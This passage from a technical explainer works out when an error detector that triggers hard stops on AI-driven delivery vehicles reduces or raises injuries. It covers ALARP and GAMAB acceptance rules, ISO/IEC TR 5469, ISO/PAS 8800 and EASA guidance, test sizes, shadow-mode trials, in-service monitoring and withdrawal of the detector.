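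A year later, the company retrains the AI function, which now makes one dangerous error in 50,000 hours. Retraining removed mostly errors that the detector used to catch, so the detector's coverage drops to 50%, much as coverage fell with training in the CARLA simulation.

| Per 100,000 hours | Original AI alone | Original AI with detector | Updated AI alone | Updated AI with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
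| Dangerous errors | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Injuries from those errors | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Injuries from unneeded stops | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total injuries | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The detector now more than doubles the number of injuries, so the company should change or withdraw it. Better detection would not be enough, because even if the detector caught every dangerous error, it would prevent one injury and cause two.

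The company could easily miss this because its accident record has improved. Injuries fell from 3 to 2.5 per 100,000 hours when the update came out, and only a comparison with the updated AI without the detector shows that they could have fallen to 1.

The more injuries the detector prevents, the more unneeded stops it can cause before it does more harm than good. With the original AI, it prevents four injuries per 100,000 hours and breaks even at 4,000 unneeded stops in that time, or one per 25 hours. With the updated AI, it prevents half an injury per 100,000 hours and breaks even at 500 stops, or one per 200 hours. The actual rate of one per 50 hours is therefore acceptable with the original AI but is four times the break-even rate with the updated one.

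A much smaller improvement in the AI would also have removed the detector's net benefit. If coverage had stayed at 80%, the detector would have added as much risk as it removed once the AI function's rate of dangerous errors had halved to one in 20,000 hours.

The least certain number is probably the share of unneeded stops that injure someone. If it were one in 500 instead of one in 1,000, the detector would provide no net benefit even with the original AI. If a person supervised the vehicles, the company would have to replace coverage with K − h, the improvement over that person working alone.

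### Rules for accepting the risk

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, considering the current state of the art. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for which risks to accept, and the common rules lead to different decisions about the delivery vehicle.

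The simplest rule is to accept whatever lowers the total risk. Under this rule, the company adds the detector to the original AI (three injuries instead of five) and removes it after the update (one instead of 2.5).

A stricter rule requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British courts take this to mean that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the company has 100 vehicles, each driving 3,000 hours a year. With the original AI and the detector, nine people a year get hurt, six of them because of unneeded stops. If a software filter could halve those stops without reducing coverage, it would prevent three injuries a year, and the company would have to install it unless it was extremely expensive. A detector can therefore reduce injuries overall and still fail ALARP. After the update, disconnecting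 the detector costs very little and prevents 4.5 injuries a year, so the company would find it hard to justify leaving the detector as it is.

French railways use the GAMAB rule (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. The result depends on what counts as the existing system. Suppose the vehicles replace human-driven vans that injure four people per 100,000 hours. The original AI fails the test alone but passes with the detector. The updated AI also passes with the detector, at 2.5 injuries per 100,000 hours, even though the detector makes it less safe. An assessor using GAMAB will find this problem only by comparing the vehicle with the best version the company could run today, which is the updated AI alone.

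All three rules count injuries regardless of who suffers them. If the dangerous errors injure pedestrians and the unneeded stops injure drivers behind, the detector reduces injuries to pedestrians from five to one and raises injuries to those drivers from zero to two. A rule that nobody's risk may increase would prevent the company from using the detector. That seems too strict, since most drivers are also pedestrians at times and benefit from the detector then. A more workable rule would cap the added risk. If the cap were one injury to following drivers per 100,000 hours, the company would have to halve the unneeded stops before deploying the detector.

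An average can also hide a high risk to a few people, such as commuters who follow the vehicles along a narrow road every morning. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a rule that appears in ISO/IEC's list of abbreviations, addresses this by limiting how much a technical system may add to any one person's risk of death. The limit is a small fraction of the natural death rate in the age group least likely to die. Whatever rule the company adopts, it should report the injuries the detector causes separately from those it fails to prevent, as aviation does with the two parts of the risk ratio.

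### Comparing the detector with the alternatives

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electronic systems, ranks ways to reduce risk. According to ISO/IEC, designers should first make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and finally give users information. A detector is a protective device, so the company should first consider improving the AI function or narrowing the operating conditions.

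In the example, retraining the AI reduces injuries from five to one, while adding the detector reduces them only to three. But the company can't be sure beforehand that retraining will work, and retraining takes time. If it takes a year, the detector will prevent six injuries across the fleet in the meantime. TR 5469 also advises against relying on a better AI alone and instead recommends an architecture that stays safe when a component fails.

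To compare narrower operating conditions, suppose six of the ten dangerous errors happen in the 10,000 hours when it is dark or raining heavily. Suppose also that the detector's coverage and rate of unneeded stops are the same in all conditions.

| Option with the original AI | Injuries in 90,000 easy hours | Injuries in 10,000 hard hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
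| Human-driven vans only | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Detector always on | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Detector on in hard hours only | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| No detector, human-driven vans in hard hours | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The detector does slightly more harm than good in easy conditions, where it prevents 1.6 injuries and causes 1.8. All of its net benefit therefore comes from driving in the dark and in heavy rain, which makes up a tenth of the total. The company would do better to use the detector only in those conditions, and better still to park the driverless vehicles then. The table probably understates how many injuries the human-driven vans cause in the dark and rain, since people are likely to have more accidents then too. Even so, parking the driverless vehicles is better than leaving the detector on all the time unless the vans injure more than ten people per 100,000 hours in those conditions,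 two and a half times their average.

Not deploying the vehicles still leaves some risk, because the parcels have to reach customers another way. If human-driven vans carry them, four people get hurt per 100,000 hours. The comparison would be different if customers collected their parcels on foot, or if each drove to a depot.

Changing how the vehicle responds to an alarm can be better than withdrawing the detector. If the updated vehicle slowed gently instead of stopping hard, only one unneeded alarm in 10,000 might injure someone, though coverage might fall to 40%. Dangerous errors would then injure 0.6 people per 100,000 hours and unneeded slowing 0.2, for a total of 0.8, compared with 1 for the updated AI alone.

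### What standards and regulators ask of detectors

A company may also have to satisfy a regulator, or a customer who expects it to follow a standard. ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 as a technical report, a type of document that informs engineers but sets no requirements. India has adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It lists four things for the developer of a detector to consider:

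- which kinds of AI fault the detector should find
- how those faults show up during operation
- how well different detectors perform
- which interventions can deal with a fault and the hazards that come with it.

The last of these, read broadly, includes the danger of the hard stop itself. If the detector also uses AI, its developers have to justify it by showing how independent it is of the AI function. In a moving machine, the alarm has to come while the machine can still reach a safe state. According to the text, if simple limits on an AI function's output are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter and the company gains nothing from using AI.

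ISO/IEC is drafting a series on the same subject, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Engineers are meant to use Part 1 alongside existing safety standards. *Artificial intelligence*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. The requirements may still change. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026.

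*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies to road vehicles. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It covers architectural measures for controlling AI failures, the design of thresholds, and the role of numerical targets in a safety argument. A detector would be one such architectural measure, and the manufacturer would have to show how it contributes to the safety of the whole system.

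EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives the most direct advice on whether to add a detector. An applicant first completes the other steps in the guidance, then judges whether enough is known about how the AI function learned its task and why it gives its answers. If not, the applicant should add another layer of protection, such as a monitor that shuts the AI-based system off and hands over to a traditional backup. Applicants are more likely to need this layer when the AI has more authority or a more critical job, and experience in service also affects the decision. EASA does not let applicants use the layer to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in security.

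Applicants must evaluate the protective layer in the safety assessment and, where necessary, make it independent of the AI function. That assessment could include a comparison of injuries with and without the detector. EASA also mentions the simpler remedy of letting users switch off an AI function whose errors distract them.

These provisions come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, which is guidance rather than law. EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still labels it as proposed.

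Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

### How much evidence the decision needs

TR 5469 has testers work out the size of a test from the failure rate they want to demonstrate and the confidence they need. Suppose a detector catches all n dangerous errors in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

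p = 3 ÷ n.

This is the highest miss rate consistent with the test results at 95% confidence. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of dangerous errors, testers therefore need about 300 dangerous errors, and the detector must catch them all. If it misses one, they need about 475. The original delivery vehicle would take three million hours to make 300 dangerous errors, or ten years of driving for the fleet of 100.

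The company's decision requires far less evidence than that. With the original AI, the detector causes two injuries for every five it could prevent, so it is worth having if its coverage is above 40%. If it catches eight of the first ten dangerous errors, the company can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 49%. The fleet has ten such errors in about four months. An assessor should therefore calculate the break-even coverage before deciding how long to test.

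Unneeded stops happen often enough for a trial to estimate their rate quickly. In 1,000 hours, the company would expect 20, and a count of 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 12 to 31 per 1,000 hours. Even the upper figure is below the break-even rate of 40. If the stops come in bursts, the range is wider and the trial has to last longer.

The hardest number to establish is the share of unneeded stops that injure someone. The detector is worth having if that share is below one in 500. Showing this by direct trial would take 1,500 unneeded stops without an injury, or 75,000 hours. Even if the true share were one in 1,000, as assumed, the chance of getting through 1,500 stops without an injury would be only 22%. A useful detector would therefore usually fail the trial, and people would be injured in the process. It is better to estimate the share by combining recorded trips, which show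 how often another vehicle is following closely, with braking tests, which show whether its driver could stop in time.

The formula assumes that the n trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred replays of the same foggy street are closer to one trial than to 300. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 suggests including rare but severe events in tests more often than they occur in real use, in proportion to their risk. Testers then have to weight the results to correct for this, as in the simulated aircraft encounters.

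### Running the detector silently first

Before connecting the detector to the brakes, the company can install it on working vehicles and only record its alarms, while a safety driver continues to guard against the AI function's errors. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe this arrangement, called shadow mode, as a way to gather field evidence without affecting safety.

Silent running still carries some risk, because the detector can slow down or crash a computer that it shares with the AI function. The trial can therefore reveal some of the faults that belong in s.

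The company should write down the pass limits before the trial starts, so that the results can't influence them. It should also fix the versions of the AI function and the detector, because results from before a change to either no longer count. Reviewers then decide, for each alarm, whether the AI function was making a dangerous error. They have to count a burst of alarms as one stop.

Misses take more effort to find than false alarms because nothing marks them in the recording. If reviewers look only at the alarms, they will conclude that the detector never misses anything. Checking random stretches of recording without alarms won't work when the AI function makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours. The company needs other signs of trouble, such as moments when the safety driver took over, another vehicle swerved, or a separate sensor gave a conflicting reading. When the driver took over,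 the company has to use simulation to determine whether harm would otherwise have followed and whether the detector's alarm came early enough to prevent it.

A silent trial can't show how following drivers react to a hard stop, whether the vehicle would have blocked a junction, or how staff would behave once they trusted the detector. The company can study these by letting the detector trigger the response at a closed site, then on a few vehicles at low speed, and comparing the results with its estimates before adding more vehicles.

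### Measuring after deployment

Once the detector controls the brakes, reviewers can't tell from an uneventful stop whether it prevented a collision. They have to keep replaying recordings in a simulator to separate useful stops from unneeded ones.

A single overall figure can also conceal a weakness. Herd and colleagues divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. With no prior knowledge, the estimate is

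(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2).

The added numbers pull the result towards 50% when there are few trials and have little effect when there are many. In a test of this method on a network that finds people and vehicles in road photographs, each person the network found counted as a success.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
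| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure seems very precise, but it is a poor guide to performance in fog. The 25% is also uncertain because the foggy photographs contain only 22 people, and it ranges from about 22% to 28% depending on the starting assumption. Herd and colleagues suggest keeping a vehicle out of such conditions or collecting more data there first. If the system can't identify its situation with certainty, their method divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, a miss that was 80% likely to have happened in rain counts as 0.8 of a miss for rain and 0.2 for dry weather.

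They tested an AI function, not an error detector. A company could use the same method to estimate a detector's coverage, counting each dangerous error as a trial and each averted one as a success, but it would have far less data. Ten dangerous errors spread over eight situations leave about one in each, and an estimate from one trial depends mostly on the starting assumption. Field data are better for tracking unneeded stops in each situation, since the fleet produces thousands of them a year. Estimates of coverage in rare conditions will have to come mainly from simulation and deliberately injected faults.

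Another limitation, which matters more for the delivery vehicle, is that the method gives old results the same weight as new ones. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the method overconfident when performance drifts. Suppose the detector averted 80 of 100 dangerous errors before the update and 10 of 20 after it. The formula would give a coverage of about 75% if the company kept all the data, and 50% if it restarted the count at the update. The company should restart the count, but it can still use the old results to decide which situations to test first.

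### Reviewing and withdrawing the detector

EASA expects organisations to keep assessing an AI-based system in service and to look for trends that erode safety margins. For a detector, the company should decide in advance which events will trigger a new comparison of risk with and without it:

- **A change to the AI function, the detector, the sensors or the response.** The comparison should be complete before the new version goes on the road.
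- **New operating conditions**, such as another city, a higher speed or the first winter.
- **An unusual number of unneeded stops.** The fleet would expect about 115 a week, and chance alone would rarely produce 150. An unexplained fall matters too.
- **An injury or near miss after an unneeded stop, or a dangerous error that the detector missed.** Such events are so rare that each one can shift the estimates.
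- **A change in how people work around the detector**, for example if staff begin to mute alarms or the company removes another check.

Approval should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, so that somebody has to renew it even if none of these events occurs. The limits need updating with each version of the AI. The detector breaks even at about 230 unneeded stops a week across the fleet with the original AI, but at 29 with the updated one. An alert set at 150 would suit the original but be far too lax for the update.

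The company usually has to decide whether to withdraw the detector before the evidence is complete, because the updated AI takes about a million hours to make 20 dangerous errors. Suppose tests suggest a fivefold improvement in the AI. Withdrawing the detector prevents 1.5 injuries per 100,000 hours if the improvement is real, but causes two more if the tests are misleading and the AI and detector perform as they did before. The company should therefore withdraw the detector if it is more than about 57% sure that the improvement is real. It doesn't have to wait for 95% confidence, because leaving a harmful detector in place also injures people. While the company collects more data, quickly switching to a gentler response may be safer than either withdrawing the detector or leaving it unchanged.

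Withdrawal needs as much preparation as deployment. Safety drivers or remote staff may have come to rely on the alarms, so the company has to tell them and restore any checks it dropped. Engineers should try the off switch on a few vehicles first, because a switch that nobody has used can cause a failure, as Cloudflare found. They should disconnect the detector from the brakes but leave it recording if it doesn't interfere with the AI function. The company can then see whether a later version of the detector or the AI function makes the detector worth reconnecting.
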